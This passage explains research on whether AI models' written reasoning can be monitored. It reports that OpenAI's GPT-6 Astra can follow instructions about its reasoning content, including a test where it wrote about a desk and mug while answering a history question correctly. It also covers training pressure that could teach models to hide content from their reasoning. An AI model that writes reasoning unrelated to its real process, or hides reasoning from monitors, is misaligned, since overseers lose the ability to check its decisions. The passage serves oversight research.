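GPT-6 Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra not to think about a history question in its reasoning. The model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. Even in a complete log of that run, the written reasoning would be unrelated to the answer.

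If developers penalise certain content in a model's reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear loss of useful evidence in those models, but expects that enough of this grading would cause one.

OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires in unrelated text. An investigator can therefore rely more on a long derivation that the model needed to reach its answer than on a short justification. The refund agent's short sentence about the deadline is weaker evidence because a current model can compare 28 with 14 without writing anything down.
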